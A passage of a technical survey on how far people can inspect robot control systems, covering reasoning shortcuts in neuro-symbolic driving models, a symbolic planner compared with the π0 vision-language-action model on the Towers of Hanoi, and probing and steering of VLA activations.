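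These figures are compatible with Siu and colleagues' finding that English text did not help, because the tasks were different. Ye and Yin's user only has to notice that a sentence differs from what they meant, while the capture-the-flag players had to work out everything a sentence allowed on a particular map. A user who asks a robot to reach column 6 within 30 steps would recognize an accurate translation and accept it without thinking of the opponent in column 3. People who tend to approve what they see may also accept some inaccurate translations. Ye and Yin note that a user's acceptance does not prove the formula is right. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) relies less on the user by having software score the back-translation and withhold the formula if the score is too low, but the score also measures only how well the translation matches the original words.

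### Judging examples instead of formulas

People may do better if they can react to behavior and leave the formula to a computer. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), the user labels short sequences of events as acceptable or not, and the software looks for a formula that fits the labels. When several formulas fit, it shows the user a sequence that some of them allow and others forbid. For a delivery robot, one such sequence is "pick up, pick up, deliver". It satisfies the rule that a delivery must follow every pickup, but the user rejects it, apparently because the robot should deliver one object before it collects the next. The software then discards every formula that allowed the sequence. The computer thus finds the revealing examples, which Hurley and colleagues' participants had to think of themselves and often could not. The method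 has so far been tested only with a simulated user, which does not get tired or approve sequences too readily, as a person might.

*Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (Cuellar, Siu and Shah, 2025) tests a related method on people. The software infers rules for packing a box, such as "every can is east of every orange", from boxes that a person has packed. It lists the rules that all the boxes satisfy, then estimates how likely each rule is to hold by chance. Suppose 30% of cans would satisfy the rule above if the objects were placed at random. One box with two cans would then satisfy it by chance with probability $0.3^2 = 0.09$, which is above the cutoff of 0.05, so the software does not keep the rule. A second box with two cans lowers the probability to $0.3^4 = 0.0081$, so the software keeps it. In the study, the inferred rules had advantages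 over rules that people stated themselves.

People without training can also use temporal logic if the task is narrow enough. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) reports that untrained users could build queries about an agent's behavior with a structured interface and understand the results, though some had trouble with the more complex options. This result is compatible with the low scores in capture the flag, because asking to see one kind of behavior is much easier than ruling out every bad one.

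All of these methods depend on the symbols in a formula referring to the right things. *GinSign* (2025) measured how often they do in programs that translate English into temporal logic. One program, NL2TL, got the logical structure right in 95% to 99% of cases across traffic-light, search-and-rescue and warehouse tasks. When each symbol also had to refer to the correct object or action in the system, its accuracy fell to between 46% and 60%. A warehouse manager could read "the robot never enters bay 2" and agree with it, while thinking of a different bay from the one the formula refers to.

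## Driving models whose symbols do not mean what their names say

If a warehouse manager misunderstands the symbol "bay 2", the engineer who defined it can explain what it means. In many hybrid systems nobody can, because a neural network learned what each symbol refers to during training. Researchers have studied this problem closely in models that decide when a car should stop. Such a model can make the right decision and apply its rules correctly but still give a false explanation, because its symbols do not mean what their names say.

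### The symbol grounding problem

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described the symbol grounding problem in 1990. He compared a computer that only manipulates symbols to a person trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every definition consists of more words the person cannot read. For the symbols to have meaning, some of them need a link to something other than symbols.

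In a hybrid system, neural networks are supposed to provide that link. An engineer writes the word "pedestrian" into a rule, and a network switches the symbol on or off for each camera image. The word has no influence on the network, so what switches the symbol on depends entirely on how engineers trained the network.

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, give the example of a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. The engineers train its network on dashcam images labelled only "stop" or "go", because marking which images contain pedestrians would cost more. Suppose the network learns to switch on "red light" for both red lights and pedestrians, and never switches on "pedestrian". The car then makes the right decision every time, but when it stops for a woman crossing the street, the reason it gives is a red light.

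Marconato and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut. The explanation is faithful, since the "red light" symbol was on and the rule did produce the stop, but the symbol is wrongly grounded because the image shows no red light. A person can notice this by comparing the explanation with the image, but not from the log alone.

### How training allows it

The model has two parts. The concept extractor is a neural network that takes an image $x$ and gives a probability to each combination of concepts $c$, such as "pedestrian, no red light". The inference layer applies the rules, $K$, to get from concepts to a decision $y$. Together they compute

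$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_c p(y \mid c; K)\, p(c \mid x)$$

In the driving example, $p(y \mid c; K)$ is 1 if the rule leads from $c$ to $y$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose the extractor gives "red light" a probability of 0.9 and "pedestrian" 0.2, and treats the two as independent. The probability that neither is present is $0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.08$, so the model stops with probability 0.92. Swapping the two probabilities would give the same result. Training compares only this result with the correct decision, so it does not penalize the network for confusing the two symbols.

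Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, formally define a reasoning shortcut as a concept extractor that fits the decisions in the training data as well as any extractor could, but whose concepts differ from the true ones. Standard training changes a network's weights to reduce its errors on that data. A shortcut leaves no errors to reduce, so standard training cannot correct it, as *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) points out.

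### Counting the shortcuts

The simplest shortcuts are deterministic, meaning that the extractor always reports the same concepts for the same kind of scene. We can describe such an extractor as a mapping $\alpha$ from the true concepts $g$ to the reported ones. If $\beta$ is the rule that turns concepts into a decision, the mapping fits the training data when

$$\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g)$$

for every combination $g$ that occurs in the data. The intended mapping reports every scene as it is, and any other mapping that fits is a shortcut. With two yes-or-no concepts joined by "or", there are four kinds of scene:

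| True scene | Right decision | Reports that lead to it | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Go | Neither | 1 |
| Red light only | Stop | Red light, pedestrian or both | 3 |
| Pedestrian only | Stop | Red light, pedestrian or both | 3 |
| Both | Stop | Red light, pedestrian or both | 3 |

The extractor can choose a report for each scene independently, so $1 \times 3 \times 3 \times 3 = 27$ mappings always give the right decision. One is intended, and the other 26 are shortcuts. The count holds even when the training data include all four kinds of scene, so more images of the same kinds would not remove any shortcuts.

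If $n_y$ combinations of concepts lead to decision $y$, the number of mappings that fit is the product of $n_y^{n_y}$ over all decisions. Marconato and colleagues applied this formula in 2023 to the rules for a real driving dataset with 21 concepts. Their result, multiplied out, has more than 900 digits.

*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) distinguishes shortcuts in which a network satisfies the rules trivially from those in which its symbols take on an unintended meaning. The car that reports a red light at every stop is close to the first kind, because its "red light" symbol only repeats the decision. A network that swaps the names "pedestrian" and "red light" belongs to the second kind. It has learned to tell pedestrians from red lights, so an engineer who noticed the swap could fix it by renaming the symbols.

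### An emergency exception

A hidden shortcut can become dangerous when the rules change. In an example from the 2023 paper, engineers reuse the car's concept extractor in an autonomous ambulance. They add an exception: in an emergency, the ambulance may pass a red light if nobody is on the road. It then approaches a pedestrian:

1. There is an emergency.
2. The extractor reports a red light and no pedestrian.
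3. In an emergency with no pedestrian, a red light does not require a stop.
4. The ambulance drives on.

The exception is sensible, and the reasoning from the reported facts is valid. The extractor had made the same mistake in the ordinary car, but no test of the car's decisions under the old rule could have exposed it.

One of the main attractions of readable rules is that people can edit them, but an edit like the one that repaired the Pong program works only if the symbols mean what their names say. Formal proofs have the same weakness. Software might prove that the car stops whenever "pedestrian" is on, but if that symbol never comes on for pedestrians, the proof doesn't show that the car will stop for them.

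### Scores on real driving scenes

Marconato and colleagues also measured the problem on BDD-OIA, a set of frames from videos of real driving. A model must decide which of four actions are possible: move forward, stop, turn left or turn right. People also labeled each frame for 21 concepts, such as "red light" and "road clear", so researchers can check a model's concepts even if they trained it without those labels.

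The driving models used DeepProbLog, a hybrid method that guarantees decisions follow the rules. The table shows average F1 scores on test frames. F1 combines precision and recall, and its maximum is 100.

| Training | Decisions | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Decision labels only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Decision labels, plus a push to use all concepts evenly | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| Decision and concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
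| Both kinds of label, plus the same push | 68.3 | 61.7 |

The model trained only on decisions chose slightly better actions than the one also trained on concept labels, but its concepts were much worse. For some actions, it output the same combination of concepts whatever was in the scene, so its explanations would have given a reader almost no information about the road.

Shortcuts account for only part of the gap between 39.4 and 100. Even the model trained with concept labels scored only about 60, partly because some concepts are hard to recognize and partly because the labels are poor. For example, many frames lack the labels that would justify a left turn. The difference of about 21 points between the two models is a fairer measure of how much training on decisions alone lowered the score.

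### Three remedies and what they cost

For the "or" rule, the same counting method shows how much each remedy helps:

| What the engineers add | Mappings that fit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27 | None |
| Concept labels for scenes with only a pedestrian | 9 | People must label images |
| Decisions under the emergency rule as well | 4 | A second set of decision labels |
| A separate network for each concept, which sees only its own object | 1 | Something must first find the objects |

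**Labeled concepts.** Labeling one kind of scene fixes what the network reports for it and divides the number of possible mappings by three, so labeling all three kinds of "stop" scene leaves only the intended mapping. Larger problems need far more labels. Twenty-one yes-or-no concepts have about two million combinations, and a flexible network can fit the labeled ones and still be wrong about the rest. Engineers could have a large vision model do the labeling, but Marconato and colleagues warn that such models sometimes get even basic concepts wrong. Engineers could also give the network a few labeled examples of each concept and have it judge new images by their similarity to these. This needs fewer labels, but it works only if images of the same concept look alike to the network.

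A few labels can also fail in practice even when they should be enough in theory. In one of the 2023 experiments, networks learned to read handwritten digits from the sums of pairs. Labels for only the digits 4 and 9 should have ruled out every shortcut, but the concept scores for three hybrid methods were only 0.1, 0.2 and 21.5 out of 100. When the researchers also trained the networks to use all ten digits evenly, the scores rose to 88.0, 98.6 and 41.5.

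Suppose the engineers train the car on two tasks at once, using the same images under both the normal rule and the emergency rule. In an emergency, the car should stop exactly when there is a pedestrian, so an extractor that fits both sets of decisions must identify pedestrians correctly. The four remaining mappings differ only in whether they report a red light when a pedestrian is also there.

Marconato and colleagues tested this remedy on digits with three sums: 0 + 1 = 1, 0 + 2 = 2 and 1 + 3 = 4. A network can satisfy all three by reading 0 as 1, 1 as 0, 2 as 1 and 3 as 4. This reading fails if the network must also give the products, because 0 × 2 becomes 1 × 1. Networks that learned only the sums had concept scores of 0, while those that learned sums and products together scored at least 98. Finding a second task that helps is difficult. Asking which digit is larger, for example, can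 rule out one shortcut but leave another.

Suppose the extractors are separate, so that one network receives only the part of the image where a pedestrian might be and another receives only the traffic light. In an empty scene the car must go, so each network has to output "no" when its object is absent. In a scene with only a pedestrian, the traffic-light network still outputs "no", so the pedestrian network has to output "yes" to make the car stop. By the same argument, the traffic-light network must output "yes" for a red light, which leaves only the intended mapping.

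In the 2023 experiments, separation was just as effective on two simple tasks whose training data contained every combination. Of the models that learned to give the right answers, none had learned a shortcut when separation was used, compared with 83% to 100% when it was not.

The argument depends on the data, however. If every pedestrian in the training images were crossing at a red light, the pedestrian network could always output "no" and the car would still stop for the light every time. Marconato and colleagues found a similar problem when they trained separated networks on only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits. The networks scored between 85 and 99 on the sums and below 1 on the digits.

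Separation is also hard to arrange on a real road, because another program has to find the pedestrians and traffic lights first. That program is usually an object detector, which makes its own mistakes. It has also typically learned from images in which people marked the objects, so the engineers still depend on labeling done by others.

### Models that signal doubt

When removing a shortcut is impractical, engineers can try to build a model that indicates which of its concepts are unreliable. Ordinary hybrid models rarely do this because, according to Marconato and colleagues, they tend to assign high confidence even to badly grounded concepts.

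Part of the reason is that most extractors treat concepts as independent. Suppose the input leaves it unclear whether there is a pedestrian or a red light, and such an extractor gives each a probability of 50%. The probability that neither is present would then be 25%, so the model would stop with a probability of only 75%. Training would penalize the extractor for this uncertainty even though it was justified.

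A method called bears avoids this by training several extractors and pushing them toward different shortcuts. Shown a pedestrian, one extractor might output "pedestrian" and another "red light". Both outputs lead to a stop, so the average decision is still "stop" with full confidence, but the average probability of each concept is 50%. If all the extractors give the same output for green lights, confidence in that concept stays high. Five to ten extractors have been enough in practice. A newer method, NeSyDM, needs only one network, which predicts the concepts in several steps so that later predictions can depend on earlier ones. In tests it matched or beat bears.

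With either method, the car's explanation could become "a pedestrian or a red light, but it is unclear which". Investigators would learn less from this than from a correct report, but it would not mislead them. Engineers can also use this uncertainty to decide which concepts people should label first. However, neither method removes shortcuts, and confidence does not prove that a concept is correct, because all the extractors in a group could have learned the same wrong meaning.

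### Listing shortcuts with a constraint solver

Engineers can look for shortcuts before training, because the shortcuts depend on the rules and the scenes in the data. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) does this with answer set programming, the kind of logic that the Baxter robot uses to plan. The program treats the meaning of each network output as an unknown and the rules as constraints. It checks that the intended meanings satisfy the constraints, then searches for any other meanings that also satisfy them.

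In a small example, a network has four outputs, which should mean the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3. The training data show only that the first and last add up to 3 and so do the middle two. If every output must mean a different digit, eight assignments fit. Fixing the second output as 1 forces the third to be 2 and leaves two assignments. Fixing the first output as 0 then leaves only the intended one. Takemura and colleagues automate this repair. Their program finds a shortcut, fixes one output on which it differs from the intended meaning, and searches again.

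The solver can also catch human errors. For the 16 pairs of digits, Marconato and colleagues counted by hand seven ways to read the even digits and seven to read the odd ones, or 49 in total. Takemura and colleagues found 36, made up of the intended reading and 35 shortcuts. Solving the equations confirms 36, because the even digits have only six solutions and so do the odd ones.

The results for driving are less encouraging. On BDD-OIA, the program found 10,000 shortcuts, its limit, in about half a second. Takemura and colleagues used only a few artificial scenes for this test, so the full dataset might allow fewer. The automatic repair succeeded only after it had set the meaning of all 21 of the network's outputs, so the rules had done almost nothing to determine what the symbols meant. On SDD-OIA, a synthetic counterpart of the same dataset, the repair failed within its limit of 100 rounds.

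A clean result from this method is useful but does not rule out every shortcut, because the method assumes that each output has one fixed meaning, whatever else is in the scene. A network that processes the whole image might correctly label a pedestrian when the light is green but omit the label when the light is red. This is one of the 26 shortcuts for the "or" rule, and a search over fixed meanings would miss it.

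### When the problem does not arise

Shortcuts do no harm if people need only correct decisions, the rules stay the same, and new scenes resemble the training data. Even then, people cannot rely on the explanations.

Symbols mean what their names say if engineers train each one on its own labels and those labels cover the combinations that matter. The Baxter robot's symbols got their meanings separately from its decisions. It still misreads some scenes, but better vision can reduce these errors without changing how it learns its symbols.

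Training on decisions alone is also safe if each decision can follow from only one combination of concepts. If the car responded differently to no hazard, a red light, a pedestrian, and both together, any wrong report would produce a wrong response, and training would correct it. Training on sums of digits is safe for a related reason, if the same network reads each digit separately and the data include pairs of equal digits. The sum of two equal digits is twice the digit's value, so it determines the digit.

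Few driving tasks meet this condition. BDD-OIA has 21 concepts and only four actions, so many scenes require the same decision.

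## A planner and an end-to-end model on the Towers of Hanoi

*The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) is the first study described in this report to give a hybrid robot and a VLA the same job. The job was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a tower one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The simulated arm used numbered blocks instead of disks and three flat areas instead of pegs. It had to move the tower from the left area to the right one, which takes at least 7 moves with three blocks and 15 with four.

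The VLA was π0, a model with public weights from the company Physical Intelligence. Both systems received the arm's position and images from the same two cameras.

### One operator

The hybrid plans in PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), a standard notation for planning problems. A PDDL operator describes a kind of action by its preconditions, which must hold beforehand, and its effects, which hold afterwards. As with the Baxter robot's rules, everything else stays the same. This puzzle needs only one operator, which picks up a block and places it somewhere else. With descriptive names, it looks like this:

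```
move(block, from, to)
  preconditions:  clear(block), clear(to), on(block, from), greater(to, block)
  effects:        on(block, to), clear(from), not on(block, from), not clear(to)
```

At the start, block 1, the smallest, is on block 2, which is on block 3. The arm may move block 1 to the right-hand area, because block 1 and the area are both clear and an area counts as greater than any block. Block 2 is then clear, but the arm may not put it on block 1, because greater(block 1, block 2) is false. The failed precondition can be used to answer a "why not?" question, as the Baxter's executability conditions can.

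The software learned this operator from demonstrations, using the method in *Few-Shot Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning for Long-Horizon Planning and Acting* (Lorang, Lu and colleagues, 2025). A person labels each demonstrated action and matches pictures that show the same arrangement of blocks. The software links the arrangements into a graph, and an answer set program searches for the simplest PDDL description that produces exactly that graph.

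The learned predicates have no descriptive names. The preconditions for the Hanoi puzzle are p1(x1, x1), p1(x2, x2), p1(x2, x3) and p2(x1, x2), where x2 is the block, x3 its old place and x1 its new one. Lorang and colleagues interpret p2 as "greater", but p1 means "on" when applied to two different objects and "clear" when applied to the same object twice. A reader who took p1 to mean "on" throughout would misread p1(x2, x2) as requiring the block to be on top of itself before the arm can move it.

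People can work out these meanings because they already know the puzzle. The names are less convincing in a kitchen example, where Lorang and colleagues again call one relation "greater". Before the arm could move a piece of bread, for example, this relation would have to hold between the bread and the table under it.

### From camera to gripper

In many hybrids, a detector supplies the planner's facts. Here the user specifies the start and the goal, and the detector only locates the blocks for the arm, so perception errors can affect the arm's movements but not the plan.

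| Stage | What does the work | What an inspector can read |
|---|---|---|
| Start and goal | The user | All the facts |
| Plan | Metric-FF, a conventional planning program | Every move and the preconditions that allow it |
| Block positions | An object detector and a second trained model | The estimated positions, but not how the models arrived at them |
| Movement | Diffusion policies | The inputs and motor commands, but not the reasons for them |
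| End of a movement | A learned stopping condition | That the movement ended, but not whether it worked |

A diffusion policy is a network that starts with random motor commands and refines them until they resemble those in its training data. The hybrid splits each move into four steps (reach for the block, grasp it, carry it to its new place and release it) and has a separate policy for each. The software gives each policy only the positions of the objects that matter for the move, measured from the gripper. An inspector can therefore rule out the position of any other block as a cause of what the policy did. However, the policy cannot steer around another block that is in the way, because it doesn't receive that block's position.

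If the stopping condition ends a step too early, the plan could continue while the block is still in the gripper or on the floor. An investigator reading a log of the plan would then see a move that the robot never completed.

### What each system achieved

A script produced all the demonstrations. π0 received 300 recordings, half of them complete three-block solutions and half starting from random legal arrangements. The hybrid received 50 demonstrations of a single pick and place, plus the labelled transitions between arrangements.

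Duggan and colleagues trained two versions of π0. The end-to-end version always received the command "Play Towers of Hanoi". The planner-guided version received one step at a time from an optimal plan, such as "Pick the blue block". The table shows success rates over 50 attempts and energy use.

| | End-to-end π0 | Planner-guided π0 | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| One move | 87% | 60% | 99% |
| Three blocks | 34% | 0% | 95% |
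| Four blocks (not in training) | 0% | 0% | 78% |
| Training time | 40 h 26 min | 39 h 42 min | 34 min |
| Training energy | 68.5 MJ | 64.9 MJ | 0.85 MJ |
| Energy per three-block attempt | 8.0 kJ | 6.9 kJ | 0.8 kJ |

The more readable system was better at the puzzle, and its training used about 80 times less energy. These figures exclude the energy used for π0's original training and the work of the people who labelled transitions for the hybrid.

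Much of the gap on three blocks may be due to movement rather than planning. If π0 completes each move 87% of the time and its errors are independent, it should complete seven moves in a row about 38% of the time ($0.87^7$), close to the 34% observed. Duggan and colleagues also attribute most of its failures to inaccurate movements, such as missed grasps. However, the errors were not fully independent, since most runs either failed early or reached the end.

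With four blocks, π0 had a 12% chance of completing 15 moves by the same estimate, but it never succeeded. It generally repeated the movements it had learned for three blocks. The hybrid's operator applies to any number of blocks, so the planner could find a new solution.

### Commands that the arm did not follow

The planner-guided π0 had a correct plan in plain language but never solved the puzzle. With three blocks, it got no further than step 9 of 14. With four, the plan was to put the top block in the middle area, but the model carried it to the right, as in the first move of the three-block solution. It completed this step only when it accidentally dropped the block while passing over the middle.

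Anyone reading the commands would have been wrong about what the arm was doing. π0 received the camera images as well as the commands, like the low-level network in a hierarchical VLA, so it could respond to a familiar scene instead of the command. The hybrid's movement policies received only the relevant positions, so they had much less input to confuse with the three-block puzzle.

Duggan and colleagues did not expect this failure, because earlier work with π0 had found that breaking a task into steps helped. They suggest that each kind of command covered too many different movements in training, while the end-to-end version could partly memorize one complete solution.

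### How far the comparison reaches

The Towers of Hanoi suits a symbolic planner unusually well because it has a handful of objects and one rule, and a few facts completely describe any arrangement. Folding a towel would be much harder to describe this way.

The hybrid also had help with the rule against putting a larger block on a smaller one. Its learning method assumes a complete, error-free graph of legal moves, and such a graph has no link for a move that breaks the rule. So although Duggan and colleagues point out that nobody gave the hybrid the rule explicitly, people had supplied it through the graph, whereas π0 had to infer it from examples of legal play.

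Tufts University's announcement, *New AI Models Could Slash Energy Use While Dramatically Improving Performance*, compares the hybrid with "standard VLAs", but π0 was the only VLA tested. The standard training script applied a conversion meant for a different format to π0's data. Duggan and colleagues kept this setting and report that switching it off does not change the overall pattern of results.

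All the tests took place in simulation. *Vector-Quantized World Model* (2026) reports complete success on a four-disk version of the puzzle on a real arm, with a system that plans using learned internal states. The ability to plan new sequences thus seems to matter more for solving this puzzle than human-readable symbols.

Duggan and colleagues describe symbolic methods as interpretable but did not measure interpretability. They could have, for example, hidden a fault in each system and timed how long engineers took to find it. Their experiment is good evidence that a readable plan need not make a robot worse at a task like this one, but it did not test whether people can use the plan.

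### Facts supplied by a vision-language model

A household robot has to discover the starting facts for itself. In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents*, Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues (2026) used a vision-language model, a network that takes images and text and produces text, to find them. Their agent explores a simulated home, opening cupboards and looking from several angles, and records facts such as inside(apple, fridge). A language model then writes the plan, while software blocks any action whose PDDL preconditions do not hold. A search program compares the remaining options by how close they come to the goal.

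The table shows success rates on two sets of household tasks, VirtualHome and ALFWorld:

| System | VirtualHome | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid, model with 4 billion weights | 94.5% | 90.3% |
| Hybrid, model with 27 billion weights | 99.0% | 95.5% |
| The larger model choosing actions directly | 62.5% | 26.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash choosing actions directly | 91.0% | 50.8% |

The readable rules achieved this only in combination with search. On ALFWorld, the larger model solved 32% of the tasks with the rules alone and 29% with search alone. The tests covered only whole actions, such as opening a fridge, not the movements of a robot arm.

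Every plan is guaranteed to be executable according to the PDDL model. Albinhassan and colleagues explain that this guarantee holds in the home only if the model is correct and each symbol refers to the right object. Most of the remaining failures came from the list of facts. In one typical case, the agent overlooked a fork that blended in with the table. An inspector would find nothing false in the list, because the fork is missing from it.

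The agent records where it looked and what it tried, which gives an investigator some evidence to use. It accepts a relation between objects only after several views or a successful interaction support it. But if the vision-language model mistakes one object for another, the record will contain the mistake too.

### A readable plan on top of a VLA

*NS-VLA* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the VLA and adds a plan above it. A fixed grammar turns "put the black bowl in the bottom drawer of the cabinet and close it" into three steps: pick up the bowl, place it in the drawer and close the drawer. A pointer marks the current step, and the VLA receives the text of that step along with the whole instruction. The pointer advances when a trained classifier labels the step complete and, for steps that use the gripper, a simple rule is also satisfied. For picking something up, the rule requires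 the gripper to be closed with its fingers still apart, which shows that it is holding something but not whether that object is a bowl or a plate.

Adding the plan improved performance. With five demonstrations per task, NS-VLA scored 76.5% on the LIBERO benchmark, compared with 71.2% for the same VLA without the plan. On the benchmark's longest tasks, it scored 42.0% against 29.3%, and on a real arm it succeeded in 60 of 100 trials against 40. The comparison included only small models trained on equally little data, so it does not show how NS-VLA would perform against the largest VLAs.

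Zhu and colleagues also measured whether the readable part matched events, which is rare in this field. After the pointer advanced, the simulator confirmed the step within three short runs of motor commands only 68% of the time, and only 23% without the gripper rule. In the other cases, anyone watching the pointer would have wrongly believed, for some time or permanently, that the robot had finished the step.

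The displayed step also had little influence on success. When Zhu and colleagues removed the plan and pointer from the finished system, its success rate on long tasks fell only from 40.6% to 38.0%. Most of the benefit seems to have come from training with the steps. In one example, the user reworded the drawer request, and the grammar produced a plan with no separate step for closing the drawer. The robot completed the task anyway, so the VLA did more than its plan listed.

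The grammar has seven kinds of action, such as "pick", "open" and "push". If an instruction cannot be divided into steps, NS-VLA treats it as a single step and behaves exactly like the ordinary VLA. NS-VLA therefore keeps the VLA's generality, but its plan for such an instruction only repeats the user's words.

A more detailed record might help investigators. *Towards Neuro-Symbolic Procedural Reasoning for Long-Horizon Vision-Language-Action Manipulation* (Chavan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a permanent log of decisions, observed changes and images for a robot that runs π0.5, a successor to π0. In early tests, the robot completed all 25 trials when a ring in the camera image marked the target. These trials did not test the log, and Chavan and colleagues have not yet evaluated the full system.

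### Plans written by a model

A vision-language model can also write the whole plan. Adami, Tubaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Structured Robot Policies from Vision-Language Models via Synthetic Neuro-Symbolic Supervision*, trained one to write behavior trees. A behavior tree is a branching set of checks and actions that the robot runs through repeatedly, such as closing the gripper if it is not yet holding the block. Given a photo, a request and a list of objects, the model wrote working trees for all 20 test requests that resembled its training data. The trees also worked on two different real robot arms.

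For less familiar requests, the model wrote trees that were correctly formatted but wrong. When asked to swap two cylinders, it wrote a tree that put one where the other was standing, without first moving the second one out of the way. When Adami and colleagues described a suction gripper, the tree turned on the suction before the arm had left its starting position.

A careful reader could catch both errors before the arm moves, which is an advantage over a VLA. But a typical tree has about 30 parts, and the people who judged temporal-logic rules often approved specifications that allowed the robot to lose. Adami and colleagues checked their trees by hand and hope to replace this with automatic checks in temporal logic, though someone would still have to write the correct formulas.

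The model also invented objects. When asked to put a black object on a white one in a scene that contained neither, it wrote a tree for `black_cylinder_0` and `white_cube_1`. Adami and colleagues argue that this is safe because the perception software will not find the objects and the robot will stop. But this check would not stop the robot if the model used the label of a real but wrong object.

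Duggan and colleagues had three vision-language models plan Hanoi moves from pictures. GPT-5, a model from 2025, produced an optimal plan in 84% of 50 attempts and an invalid one in the rest, while two much smaller models produced no valid plans. Software can easily catch an invalid plan by checking each move against the operator, so the plan's source matters little if the operator and the starting facts are right. If a model also supplies the facts, the same software will accept a plan based on a false fact. When a model writes a valid but strange plan, the reasons for choosing it are in the model's weights.

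## Looking inside end-to-end robot policies

An engineer with the weights of a vision-language-action model (VLA) can record or change any of its activations and rerun the same moment with everything else held fixed. Since 2025, researchers have used this access to find information they can interpret inside VLAs and to change what robots do by editing it. If these methods work well enough, people may be able to inspect an end-to-end policy without written rules.

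### Reading facts with probes

A probe is a small model that engineers train to read a chosen piece of information out of a network's activations. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, built probes for OpenVLA, a VLA with 7 billion weights that anyone can download. Each of its layers produces a list of 4,096 activations, $h$, from which the probe computes

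$$\hat{y} = \sigma(Wh + b)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps each result to a value between 0 and 1, so each entry of $\hat{y}$ is the estimated probability that one statement, such as on(bowl, plate), is true. The probe learns $W$ and $b$ from examples, while OpenVLA stays unchanged.

The examples came from a simulator, where software can directly check facts such as whether a bowl is on a plate. Lu and colleagues recorded five successful runs of each of ten tasks, all of which required a simulated arm to move a black bowl to a plate. They started with 224 statements about objects, such as grasped(bowl), and 12 about actions, such as should-move-towards(plate), then dropped those whose truth almost never changed. On runs left out of training, the probes were more than 90% accurate in most layers.

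The result resembles the list of facts in a hybrid robot. Lu and colleagues sent the probes' output to DIARC, a symbolic reasoning system, and displayed the facts while the arm moved. After a run, a person can use a slider to see which facts changed at each step. DIARC could also use the facts to detect contradictions, such as a bowl being both on the plate and in a drawer.

The accuracy figures probably overstate the probes' ability. Apart from the two bowls, every object started in the same place in every task, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that this made the statements much easier to predict. They also kept statements that were true in as few as 1% of frames. For a statement that is true in 5% of frames, a probe that always output "false" would be 95% accurate. Because every run succeeded, the results do not show whether the probes would detect a dropped bowl.

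*Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence from four VLAs and more varied data, including recordings of real robots. The probes accounted for 81% to 100% of the variation in the gripper's position. Some of these models receive the arm's position as an input, which makes it easy to find inside them, but OpenVLA must infer it from a single image. The probes predicted the model's next movement less accurately.

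### Steering a robot by editing its activations

Finding "slow" inside a network does not show that it slows the arm. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested such links by changing activations while the model ran, which researchers call steering. They worked on the feed-forward part of each layer, whose output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

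$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\, w_i$$

Training fixes the vectors $w_i$, and the activations $f_i(x)$ depend on what the robot sees and hears. Since these VLAs started as models that produce text, each vector makes certain words more likely. One vector in π0-FAST, a relative of π0, makes "slow", "slowest" and "calm" more likely. To steer the robot, Häon and colleagues chose a group of vectors with similar words and set their activations to one number, such as 10, whatever the input.

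In simulation, OpenVLA's gripper moved about 28% farther with "fast" vectors than with "slow" ones. The researchers then trained π0-FAST to put a toy penguin in a basket with a real arm. The training examples included low, medium and high lifts, but the instructions never mentioned height. When the researchers activated six "low" vectors, the arm followed the lowest paths of any version tested. In a similar task, "slow" vectors led to the smallest movements, but the steered model only proposed these movements while the unsteered model drove the arm.

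The "high" and "fast" vectors had little effect, perhaps because the arm already moved high and fast. Random vectors also made little difference, which suggests that the "low" and "slow" vectors worked because of what they represented, not just because they disturbed the network.

Buurmeijer and colleagues combined steering with probes. If a probe predicts that the arm will lift an object by 14 cm and the limit is 10 cm, their software makes the smallest change to the activations that lowers the prediction to 10 cm. They used this method to influence how a real arm running π0.5 picked up a mug of coffee. Without steering, the arm took the mug by the handle in 14% of 50 trials and otherwise put a finger in the coffee. The figure rose to 46% when the instruction asked for the handle, 38% with Häon and colleagues' method, and 74% with probe-based steering. When the arm had to choose between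 a banana and a metal fork for a blender, steering raised the share of trials in which it chose the banana from 52% to 100%.

These effects on real robots are large, but they do not make a robot safe. The method guarantees only the probe's prediction, which the arm's movement may not match, and about a quarter of the steered grasps still ended with a finger in the coffee. Someone also has to label examples to train the probe.

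### Finding features with sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only what someone has thought to look for. If Delfosse and colleagues had probed a Pong network for the ball's position, they might have found it and still missed the agent's reliance on the enemy's paddle. A sparse autoencoder looks for recurring patterns without being told what they are. It approximates the activations as a sum of a few items from a long list:

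$$h \approx \sum_i z_i d_i, \quad \text{with most } z_i = 0$$

Each item $d_i$ is called a feature, and $z_i$ is its strength at that moment. Training needs no labels, because it only rewards accurate approximations that use few features. People then examine when each feature is active and try to name it. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, represented each list of 4,096 OpenVLA activations with about 64 features from a set of 32,768.

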